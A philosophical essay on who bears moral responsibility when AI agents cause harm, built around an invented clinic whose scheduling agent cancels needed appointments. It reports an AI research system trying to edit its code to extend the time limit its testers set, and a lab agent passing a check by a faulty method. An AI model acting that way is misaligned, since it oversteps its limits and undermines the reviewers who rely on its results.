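# Moral responsibility for what AI agents do, and what human review of their working changes

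## What responsibility, an AI agent and a review of its working are

A person is morally responsible for something when it would be right to praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this requires certain powers and capacities, which normal adults may have and very young children lack. Most philosophical work on the subject concerns people who do things themselves or get other people to do them. AI companies now sell software that carries out whole tasks on someone's behalf, and when that software harms somebody, people disagree about whom to blame. The candidates are the company that built the software, the organisation that put it to work, the person who gave it the task, the person who checked what it did, and the software itself. Organisations often respond by appointing someone to check what the software does. Whether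 this changes who is responsible, and for what, is a separate question from whether it prevents mistakes.

### AI agents and their working

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as using software tools, without a person choosing each one. A chatbot mostly returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a receptionist that two bookings are duplicates. The mistake does no harm unless the receptionist decides to delete one. An agent with access to the calendar can delete the booking without the receptionist's decision.

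*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an AI agent as a large language model joined to an "action layer". The model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns the user's goal into a plan, and the action layer executes the plan by running code, editing files or calling other programs. The user therefore hands over decisions about how to do the job as well as the labour. The primer's example is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had chosen its goal and set a time limit on experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system should have made it faster, but instead tried to edit the code to extend the limit, a step nobody had chosen.

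An agent's working is the record of how it reached an action: the plan, any written reasoning, the commands it sent to other programs, and the logs. Passi and Singh distinguish working from method. A method is a procedure that a community has agreed on and often validated. An agent instead generates its procedure during the task and revises it when it encounters an error, so a complete and tidy log can still record a bad procedure.

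In philosophy an "agent" is anyone who acts, usually a human being. Engineers also call some software an "agent", but the name doesn't show whether software can be responsible.

### A constructed example: the clinic

In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent to manage its appointments. A software company, the developer, built the agent. The clinic is both the deployer, because it put the agent to work, and the principal, because the agent acts on its behalf. It gave the agent a standing task that includes removing duplicate bookings. A clerk at the clinic must read the agent's log and approve each batch of changes before they take effect.

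One day the agent classifies 40 real follow-up appointments as duplicates. The clerk approves the batch, and the agent cancels all 40. One of the patients has relapsed, and no doctor notices because she does not come in.

The story leaves out facts that reasonable people will want before they blame anyone. It omits how long the clerk had to review the log, whether the log contained enough to tell a follow-up from a duplicate, and what would have happened to a clerk who kept refusing batches. It also omits what the developer knew about the agent's error rate and what the clinic had asked about it.

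### Senses of responsibility

Two people can disagree about who is "responsible" for the missed relapse only because they mean different things by the word. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish these meanings using the example of a scientist handling a glass tube of poison. In one version, a fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She causes the deaths, but she is not a fitting target for blame. In another version, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, so she both causes the deaths and is morally responsible for them. She can also be responsible for safety in the laboratory, meaning that it is her job to seal the room and check the tubes for cracks, even on days when nothing breaks.

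The developer, the clinic, the clerk and the agent are all causally responsible for the cancellations, because the 40 appointments would have stayed in the calendar if any one of them had been absent. Causation therefore excludes bystanders but does not show which of the four is to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, understood broadly enough to include a person who gives an order but does not carry it out.

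The scientist's job of checking the tubes is an example of prospective responsibility, which is a duty, held before anything goes wrong, to guard against a type of harm. Such duties often come with a role. Baum and colleagues give the examples of a driver, who must guard against collisions, and a surgeon, who must guard against harm in the operation. A clerk who approves a batch unread has failed in a duty even if every cancellation is correct and nobody is hurt, while one who reads every line with care may still approve a cancellation that hurts someone. Baum and colleagues adopt the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people are responsible for after the event depends on what they had a duty to guard against before it.

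Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame, and it normally requires fault. A person can be blameworthy even if nobody blames or punishes them, for example because the wrong is too small to bother with.

Answerability is weaker. A person is answerable for what happened if others can legitimately demand that she explain and justify it. Baum and colleagues separate two good replies to such a demand. A justification denies that there was any fault, while an excuse concedes the fault and denies that it deserves blame. Say the patient asks the clinic why her appointment disappeared. The clinic might try to justify itself by showing that its instructions to the agent and its checks were as good as its duty to patients required. Or it might admit that the checks were poor and plead that nobody there could reasonably have discovered this. Either reply, if true, blocks the step from answerability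 to blame, and neither makes the patient's question improper. Some philosophers go further and defend a strict moral answerability, which holds even where there was no fault at all. (The term has rival uses. In David Shoemaker's theory, for instance, answerability concerns a person's evaluative judgements.)

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It only partly overlaps with blame. In many legal systems, an employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Plenty of blameworthy conduct also breaks no law.

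The clinic has several candidates for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The analysts who studied the case found it hard to place the blame on a single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several people bear some responsibility and it is hard to work out how much each bears. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions.

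### The control and epistemic conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person could influence what happened. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake. (The encyclopedia's entry on computing counts three conditions, because it lists causal influence and free choice separately.)

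A bus brakes hard and throws a standing passenger against another, who falls. The first passenger may see what is about to happen but cannot prevent it, so she fails the control condition. The scientist with the fly in her eye is in a similar position. Force and coercion are the standard examples of this failure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*.

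Philosophers disagree about how much control a person needs to be responsible for an action. Harry Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides on an action for his own reasons, unaware that another man, Black, would have made him do it had he wavered. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems responsible for it. Some philosophers take this to suggest that responsibility depends on how a person actually came to act, not on whether he had an alternative. Critics doubt that the example removes every alternative. A similar puzzle could arise in the clinic if the scheduling software would have cancelled the appointments whatever the clerk clicked. She would still have approved the cancellations freely, but it would be odd to say that she influenced the outcome.

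The encyclopedia illustrates the epistemic condition with a man called John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger, but he did not know what he was doing. Philosophers have proposed four things a person must be aware of to be blameworthy: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. A clerk who believed the agent's label would know that she was approving cancellations, that cancelling a needed follow-up is bad for a patient, and (presumably) that she could refuse, but not that these 40 appointments were needed. Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight must be. Some would require her to foresee this kind of outcome, a missed relapse, while for others it is enough that she could foresee harm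 to some patient.

Ignorance is not always an excuse. If John had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button describing what it did, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for not knowing, and that his ignorance excuses him at most partly for Mary's injury. This is the "should have known" half of the condition, and a duty to review has most of its effect here. A duty to read the log is a duty to find something out, so a clerk who skips the log may be to blame for what she does not know. But the log must contain the information she lacked. If John's booklet had not mentioned the button, throwing it away would still have been careless, but it would not be the reason he mistook the button for a light switch.

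Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, think culpable ignorance is much rarer than this suggests. They argue that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't, we must look for an earlier failure that he knew was wrong when it happened. This argument would undermine much ordinary blame. Opponents point to cases like the babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though the danger never occurred to her. Whether the clerk is to blame may well depend on who is right, since people who skim a log seldom think at the time that they are doing wrong.

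### Kinds of review

A review is a person's examination of an agent's action or working, before or after it takes effect, with some power to stop, correct or report it. Someone who studies the log but can do nothing about it is not reviewing, and neither is someone who clicks "approve" without looking.

Passi and Singh distinguish steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing, which happen at different times. Steering takes place before the agent starts. For example, the clinic could have barred it from cancelling any follow-up. In real-time monitoring, a person watches the run, or the agent pauses at set points for approval. The clerk's approval counts as real-time monitoring under this scheme because it comes before the cancellations but after the agent has started work. Post-hoc auditing takes place after the run and reconstructs what the agent did. With an audit at the end of the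 week, the clinic might restore 39 of the appointments in good time but still be too late to help the patient who had relapsed.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also distinguishes reviewers by their causal role, following the philosopher Kevin Baum and the legal scholar Johann Laux. A human "in the loop" makes a contribution the process needs to produce any output, while a human "on the loop" stands outside the normal process and can prevent, modify or override its output. The clerk is in the loop, because no batch goes through without her. On Baum and Laux's account, oversight proper belongs to the person on the loop. Someone who must approve every output is a gate, and she provides no oversight if she approves as a matter of routine. This is stricter than everyday usage, which treats approving each step as a standard example of human oversight. Because the clerk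 must approve every batch, she has a causal part in every cancellation, even if she examined none of them.

Reviews also differ in whether they examine the result, a single action or the working. Passi and Singh report a case from a biology laboratory in which an agent got an acceptable result by a faulty method. Researchers asked the agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted procedure was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the tolerance the team had set, and the researchers at first believed it had succeeded. They then checked its working and found that it had used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A reviewer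 who checked only the result would have passed it, with no warning that the method could fail on the next data set, where the chosen fly might not be typical.

The agent's result in the clinic was wrong, but a reviewer might not have noticed. Someone checking only the calendar would have seen fewer apparent duplicates, as the clinic wanted, and someone checking a single cancellation would have seen a patient's name, a date and the label "duplicate". To find out why the agent had applied that label, the clerk would have needed its working and a log of how it had matched the bookings.

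## The argument that no person is responsible for what the agent does

When a machine harms someone, we usually blame the company that made it or the person who was operating it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that blaming either of them is often unfair when the machine learns, and that nobody else is left to blame. Much of the later debate consists of attempts to extend or refute his argument.

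### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same goes for simple things without a manual. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

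With a learning machine, nobody can write the manual. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings that its makers and operators can neither predict nor control.
3. So its makers and operators cannot foresee or control the particular things it does.
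4. Nobody else can do so either, because supervision by a human expert is often impossible or too expensive.
5. So for a growing class of machine actions no person is responsible, and holding someone responsible anyway would be unjust.

In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn the building's traffic by trial and error. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. It could not have designed such waits out either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child.

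Premise 4 concerns review. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers tuned it to miss very few cancers, so it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the idea of having a pathologist confirm every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program is meant for places that have no pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He adds that supervision also fails when the machine has more information than its operator, or works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow. But if a pathologist needs an hour to reach a diagnosis and a minute to confirm one, the program is worth having even with a pathologist beside it, though a one-minute check may not catch much.

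The clinic's scheduling agent may not learn on the job, in which case premise 2 is false of it. But the argument would also work with a weaker premise. Passi and Singh argued that an agent makes up its procedure during the task, so neither the developer nor the clinic chose the steps that led to the 40 cancellations, and they may have been unable to predict those steps.

Matthias thinks society won't give these machines up, and he doesn't conclude that it should. He thinks morality and law will have to find some way of dealing with the gap.

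### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a harsher conclusion about weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI's reasons might be that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and considers each candidate in turn.

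Suppose the programmers were not negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a truly autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair for existing weapons but not for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer's orders influence what those weapons do without determining it. That leaves the machine, which he rules out because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous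 for their commanders to control but not autonomous enough to be responsible for what they do.

To conclude that using the weapon is wrong, Sparrow needs the further premise that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He defends this as the least respect we owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. He makes an exception for accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. An army could decree that the officer will take the blame, but that would be unjust to the officer.

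This further premise has no obvious counterpart outside war. Ordinary products occasionally cause injuries for which nobody is to blame, and few people would ban them for that reason. Sparrow is also writing about machines that have something like beliefs, desires and values of their own, which they can revise, and a scheduling agent may not be such a machine. Even if he is right about weapons, his argument therefore gives the clinic little reason to avoid using a scheduling agent.

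### Human approval of each strike

Sparrow considers the safeguard that the clinic adopted, having a person approve each action before it takes effect. The manager of a US Army programme to build robotic forces assured him that a person would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow accepts that such approval avoids the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but he doubts that it will last, because the reasons armies want autonomous weapons also count against keeping the approver. In air combat, the time available for a decision may become too short for a person to make it. The radio link between the weapon and its overseer is an easy target for the enemy. A force that waits for approval is also at a disadvantage against one that does not, so once one country drops the approver, every other country has a strong incentive to follow.

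This is a prediction about incentives, which differ from place to place. Nobody is trying to jam the clinic's network, and a duplicate booking does little harm if it stays in the calendar for another hour. But the clinic presumably bought the agent to save staff time, and reading the log takes up the clerk's time. The better the agent seems to work, the harder it will be to justify paying her to read it.

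Sparrow also thinks a version of the problem remains while the approver is still there. He describes research on displays for fighter pilots, in which software interprets radar data and shows each object as an icon, marked as probable friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icon. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the icon is wrong. The clerk relies on the label "duplicate" in much the same way.

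### Which kind of responsibility is missing

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think this is too narrow and distinguish four gaps.

- The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. An automated car crashes, the crash was avoidable, and yet no individual could have predicted or prevented it, so everyone has a legitimate excuse.
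- The moral accountability gap concerns explanation between people. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system cannot tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
- The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe the public an account of their decisions. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not say why.
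- The active responsibility gap concerns prospective responsibility. The manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that limiting the harm her product does is not her job, or engineers may know their duty and lack the skill or the motivation to fulfil it.

In the clinic, one of these gaps can close while another stays open. A good log might let the clinic tell the patient exactly how the agent matched her two bookings, which would close the moral accountability gap without settling whether anyone was to blame. In *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), an overview of the debate, Da Silva objects to the fourfold scheme for a similar reason. He thinks the four problems have different causes and solutions, and that giving them one name invites confusion. The active responsibility gap looks like the opposite of the problem Matthias raised, because if the manager ignores a duty to limit harm,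 there may well be someone to blame.

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our theories allow us to assign and how much we strongly feel that somebody should bear. A gap can therefore exist even when somebody bears some responsibility. When a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned, an inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to punish. That case involved no learning machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise note that companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI did.

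John Danaher also describes a retribution gap, in which people want someone punished but no one is a suitable target. Da Silva explains that this differs from a responsibility gap because it starts from the wish to punish. That wish is dangerous because it can lead people to look for a scapegoat, and the clerk whose name is on the approval is easy to blame.

### Whether foreseeing the kind of harm is enough

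Matthias admits that a manufacturer may know how often its machines go wrong, for instance that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the optimum. He thinks this is irrelevant, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But blame does not require certainty. A driver who runs red lights does not know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, and we blame him because he knew the risk.

The argument therefore depends on what "relevant" means in premise 1. If the relevant facts include exactly what the machine will do, makers and operators don't know them, but by that standard hardly anyone would be responsible when a risk they took caused harm. If the relevant facts are what sort of harm is likely and how often, premise 1 is plausible, but makers and operators can often find them out. In the clinic's case, the dispute over how specific foresight must be may not matter, because a missed follow-up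 is one of the most predictable harms from software that deletes appointments.

Sparrow can grant all this, since he already accepts it for artillery. He objects that the weapon makes its own choice, which comes between the officer and the deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, answer him with his own example. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Joseph Kony, the group's leader, and those of his lieutenants who were old enough were responsible for the killings that followed. The children's choices do not excuse the adults who armed them. Likewise, it is negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let him drive off alone.

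They do accept that a gap can arise with children. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a British toddler, James Bulger. If we suppose that the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. The parents had not given the boys a dangerous task and, on this supposition, could not have foreseen the danger, whereas Kony had assigned such a task and plainly knew the danger. An organisation that puts an AI agent to work is like Kony in that it assigned the task, even if its purpose is innocent.

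These examples show that a delegate's choices don't automatically release the person who delegated from responsibility. But in each example it was already wrong to delegate, so the examples don't show that a person who delegates is to blame for every mistake the delegate makes. An organisation that tests an agent properly and limits what it can do may have done nothing wrong.

### Whether the two conditions are too strict

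Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant point out that human agents also fall short of the control and epistemic conditions. People often misjudge why they are doing something, and they can be poor at predicting what they will do under pressure. We still hold them responsible. If Matthias's standard would excuse most people, it is probably too high. This doesn't show that AI developers meet a reasonable standard, though. An engineer may know far less about what a model will do in a clinic he has never visited than about his own habits.

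Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give our actual practice of blaming people. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps to an older one about whether being responsible or holding people responsible is more basic. On one view, a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and blame is correct only if it fits those facts. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, responsibility consists in reactions like resentment and gratitude. Oimann and Tollon found no author who holds Strawson's view and also believes in the gap. That is unsurprising, since someone who starts from our practices can say that those practices will adapt to new machines. But practices can be mistaken. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them,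 so a follower of Strawson still has to say which reactions are fitting, which is hard to do without mentioning knowledge and control.

### Whether choosing to deploy an unpredictable system is control

The clinic couldn't control which bookings the agent would label as duplicates, but it did control whether to use the agent, what the agent could delete, and whether to keep using it. Matthias notices this kind of control when he remarks that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, but he sets it aside as a separate matter. This control is probably what matters most for blame. If the clinic was wrong to let the agent delete bookings freely because it might delete needed appointments, and the agent then does so, it would be artificial to blame the clinic for the decision but not for the result.

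If the decision was reasonable, however, Simpson and Müller accept that there is a gap. In their example, engineers must build a bridge to a certain degree of reliability, called the tolerance level, which depends on the costs of building, the value of the bridge, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. If the bridge collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if the cause is a once-in-300-years rainstorm, and a stronger bridge would have been a waste of money, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because nobody failed to do anything that morality required.

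Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still owe compensation for it. A company that sells a malaria drug may know that a small share of patients will hallucinate. If the drug is valuable enough, the company is not blameworthy for selling it, but Simpson and Müller hold that it is still responsible for the side effects and may owe compensation.

Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using robots in war. The risk to non-combatants must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. Reducing the total number of deaths isn't enough. They borrow an example in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which lowers expected deaths to 20. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million.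 This lowers expected deaths to 11, but it seems wrong because a minority faces five times its original risk for the benefit of everyone else. Similarly, a scheduling agent might reduce booking errors overall while patients with frequent follow-ups, whose appointments look most alike, lose more appointments than they did under a human scheduler. Under these conditions, the clinic should not use such an agent, even though it makes fewer errors on average.

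Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. We know roughly what reasonable care is for a bridge, but the dispute is over whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI, when manufacturers, programmers and users all affect how a system behaves. This is a fair criticism, but the gap would then exist because people have not yet agreed what care requires, which they can work to change.

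### Whether a gap is a problem

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not worry much about them. In his view, a manufacturer, programmer or operator whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is clearly blameworthy, however autonomous the system was. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious.

Champagne makes two replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. The first is that Königs has not taken autonomy seriously. If a robot really makes its own decisions, its makers cannot foresee or limit what it does, and a bad outcome is no evidence that they were careless. Champagne compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who choose their own direction. He asks whether we would issue that revolver to police officers, and presumably we would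 not. But if a police chief did issue it and a bullet hit a passer-by, most people would blame the chief, as Königs would. Champagne himself says that nobody has yet built such a robot, and that the way to deal with one would be to put pressure on people before they release it.

His second reply is that an unproblematic responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. This depends on what "gap" means. On Da Silva's account, it can mean just a mismatch between theory and intuition, and whether the mismatch is bad is a separate question. Champagne's argument from consequences is stronger. If people can escape blame, they have less reason to prevent harm, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that victims are less likely to get compensation. These are real problems, though liability rules might reduce them without anyone being to blame.

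Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when we face a tragic choice, one in which even the right action does serious harm. According to Da Silva's summary, Danaher considers three ways of dealing with such choices: denying that they are tragic, making them and bearing the burden, or handing them to someone or something else. A machine feels no anguish, so handing the choice to a machine may cause less suffering than handing it to a person. We get that benefit only if we don't then look for a human to blame.

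The cancellations in the clinic were a mistake, and nobody faced a tragic choice. Danaher's argument would apply if, say, the clinic had one free appointment and two patients in equal need of it. Even then, someone would have to check that the patients' needs were equal, and the clinic would remain responsible for deciding to hand such choices to the agent.

### What remains of the argument in the clinic

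Neither the agent's unpredictability nor its choice of steps is enough to clear everyone of blame. The argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that nobody is to blame for the missed relapse if everyone involved took all the care they should have and the agent cancelled the 40 appointments anyway.

Whether this is such a case depends on what the developer and the clinic knew and did. If the developer knew that the agent often confused follow-ups with duplicates and didn't tell the clinic, the developer is to blame, even though it could not have named the 40 patients. If the developer gave a clear warning and the clinic ignored it, most of the blame moves to the clinic, in line with Sparrow's remark about buyers who know a weapon's limitations. The clinic could also have barred the agent from cancelling any follow-up. That would have been little trouble, so the clinic would need a good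 reason for not having done it.

There is a real responsibility gap here only if the developer tested the agent on records like the clinic's and reported the results honestly, patients were safer with the agent than with the previous scheduler, no easily added restriction would have prevented the error, and the clerk had time to read the log and did so properly. All of this could be true, but it is a lot to assume about an agent that cancelled 40 needed appointments in one batch, and anyone who claims that nobody was to blame should have to show that these conditions were met.

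The clerk's position is the least certain. If she could not tell a follow-up from a duplicate by reading the log, she is like Sparrow's pilot looking at a false icon, and she may have an excuse even if the developer and the clinic have none. If all three have an excuse, the patient still wants to know why her appointment disappeared. Maximilian Kiener tries to give such a patient someone to ask by proposing that a person can take responsibility after the event without having been at fault.

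## Whether the agent itself can be responsible

If the developer, the clinic and the clerk all have an excuse, the agent is the only candidate left. Sparrow quickly dismissed machines, arguing that nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. But philosophers disagree about whether blame requires a capacity to suffer. Other proposed conditions are that the agent responds to moral reasons, has aims of its own, is conscious, or can improve when people blame it. A faulty boiler could also cause cancellations and be repaired or switched off, so these facts alone don't make the agent responsible.

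### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), argued that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. It must be interactive, so that it and its surroundings affect each other; autonomous, in the thin sense that it can change its own state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which it operates. Anything with these properties is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or evil. Whether a system has them depends on how closely we look. A program may seem adaptable to its user but look like a fixed set of rules to an engineer who can read the code.

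The clinic's agent might well qualify as a moral agent, at least from the clerk's point of view. But Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog does good when it finds a missing walker, but it thinks it is playing a game and isn't responsible for the rescue. So their theory, if correct, shows only that we can evaluate what the clinic's agent did as bad and act to stop it happening again, not that the agent deserves blame for the missed relapse.

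### The comparison with companies

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), comes closer to allowing that an AI agent could be blamed. We hold companies responsible, though they aren't human. If a board votes separately on each question that bears on a decision, its answers can even commit the company to a position that most directors reject. List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Some companies meet these conditions, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't.

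Companies, unlike AI agents, are made of people. When a court asks a company why it ignored a safety warning, the person who answers knows what it is to be injured. A fine works because somebody cares about the money. The comparison therefore shows that a responsible agent need not have a single mind of its own, but it doesn't show that something with no minds in it at all could be responsible.

Whether an agent can be responsible seems to depend on whether it can reject an aim for good reasons, wherever the aim came from. A soldier who shoots prisoners on command is to blame, although the aim was his officer's, because he could have seen why the order was wrong and refused it. The same test would apply to an AI agent even if it had no interests of its own. Economists who study delegation usually assume that the person hired has his own interests, which pay and penalties must align with the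 employer's. Baum and colleagues drop this assumption for AI agents, which in their view have no rival interests but may have dispositions that diverge from what their principals want. The clinic's agent, for example, had no stake in cancelling anything.

### Whether blame requires consciousness

In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz denies that algorithms are moral agents. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble zombies because they cannot feel, so they don't know what it is to hurt someone, and nothing matters to them. An algorithm can follow the rule "do not cancel a needed appointment", but it has no values that could lead it to adopt the rule or regret breaking it.

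A defender of the functional view will ask what the feeling adds if the behaviour is the same, and can point out that a person born unable to feel physical pain can still be to blame for breaking someone's arm. But such a person knows fear, grief and disappointment, so the example doesn't show that someone who had never felt anything could understand the wrong. Véliz's argument is strongest against blaming a machine for not caring about someone, since that accusation makes little sense if the machine cannot care about anything. It is weaker against criticism meant to change what a machine does, which doesn't presuppose that the machine cares.

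### Punishing a machine

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the idea that Sparrow found hopeless. It imagines future military robots that feel no pain and can make moral distinctions only in their own field, such as telling soldiers from civilians. They also have "machine guilt", a mechanism triggered by human criticism. It records that an action was wrong, measures how wrong it was, and uses both to change how the robot evaluates similar actions later. The essay argues that blame serves certain purposes, such as marking an action as wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. Blaming a robot that can do wrong, acknowledge it and improve would serve those purposes, so the essay concludes that such a robot deserves blame.

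The essay concedes that punishment may by definition have to harm someone. It therefore proposes disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation, which would resemble punishment. This could teach other robots and restore public trust, which are among the standard reasons for punishing people. A human offender may need to feel the pain of guilt in order to reform. If a robot can reform without that pain, that is better, and wanting it to suffer anyway is questionable.

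This dismisses too quickly one traditional view of punishment, on which serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer whether or not any good comes of it. Someone can hold that view without being a sadist. The essay itself raises another difficulty at the end. If engineers can build a robot that improves when they punish it, they could presumably build one that improves when they simply tell it what it did wrong, so punishing it would be a roundabout way of repairing it.

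The objection is stronger for the kind of agent the clinic uses. Developers usually leave a language model's internal settings fixed while customers use it. If the clerk scolds the agent, it may apologize fluently and still make the same mistake in the next session, unless somebody stores a note or retrains the model. Someone at the clinic or the developer has to correct it, and the agent can't be at fault if they don't.

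### Tigard and Noh

Some philosophers look for a position between full responsibility and none. Floridi and Sanders widened the definition of an agent, whereas Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, starts from how people hold others responsible. We criticise, sanction and demand better from many things, and some of these responses could guide a learning machine. He notes that we also fine corporations, although they can hardly feel remorse. He admits that the result falls short of the robust responsibility of human adults, and that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI more intelligent than we are. His proposal resembles how we treat a toddler who hits her brother. We tell her off so that she learns, without thinking that she is blameworthy. That may be sensible, but it leaves a responsibility gap for anyone who thinks there must be a blameworthy party.

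Hyungrae Noh's *Beyond the Responsibility Gap* (2025) divides responsibility between people and some AI systems. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Noh accepts that AI systems lack the conscious understanding, intention and control that ordinary blame requires. He uses Floridi's idea of "censorship", a duty to monitor and modify systems, and if necessary to disconnect or delete them. He assigns this duty to programmers, users and developers, even for harms that nobody intended or foresaw, and also to AI systems that are autonomous enough. Naoe (2025) similarly argues for spreading responsibility unevenly across networks of people and artifacts.

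Noh's duties are prospective, and they are easy to understand when they apply to people. The clinic should watch what its agent does and disconnect it if it starts deleting real appointments. For the agent, the duty works best as a design requirement, such as stopping to ask before it cancels 40 appointments at once. If it failed to stop, we could say it had breached its duty, but we would still need one of the other conditions to justify blaming it.

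### How well language models respond to moral reasons

Researchers can more easily test whether a system responds to moral reasons than whether it feels anything. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) takes up a distinction that Julia Haas and colleagues draw between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to reach such answers for the right reasons. A model might imitate moral reasoning convincingly without stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that if competence also requires motivation and concern for others, current models don't have it.

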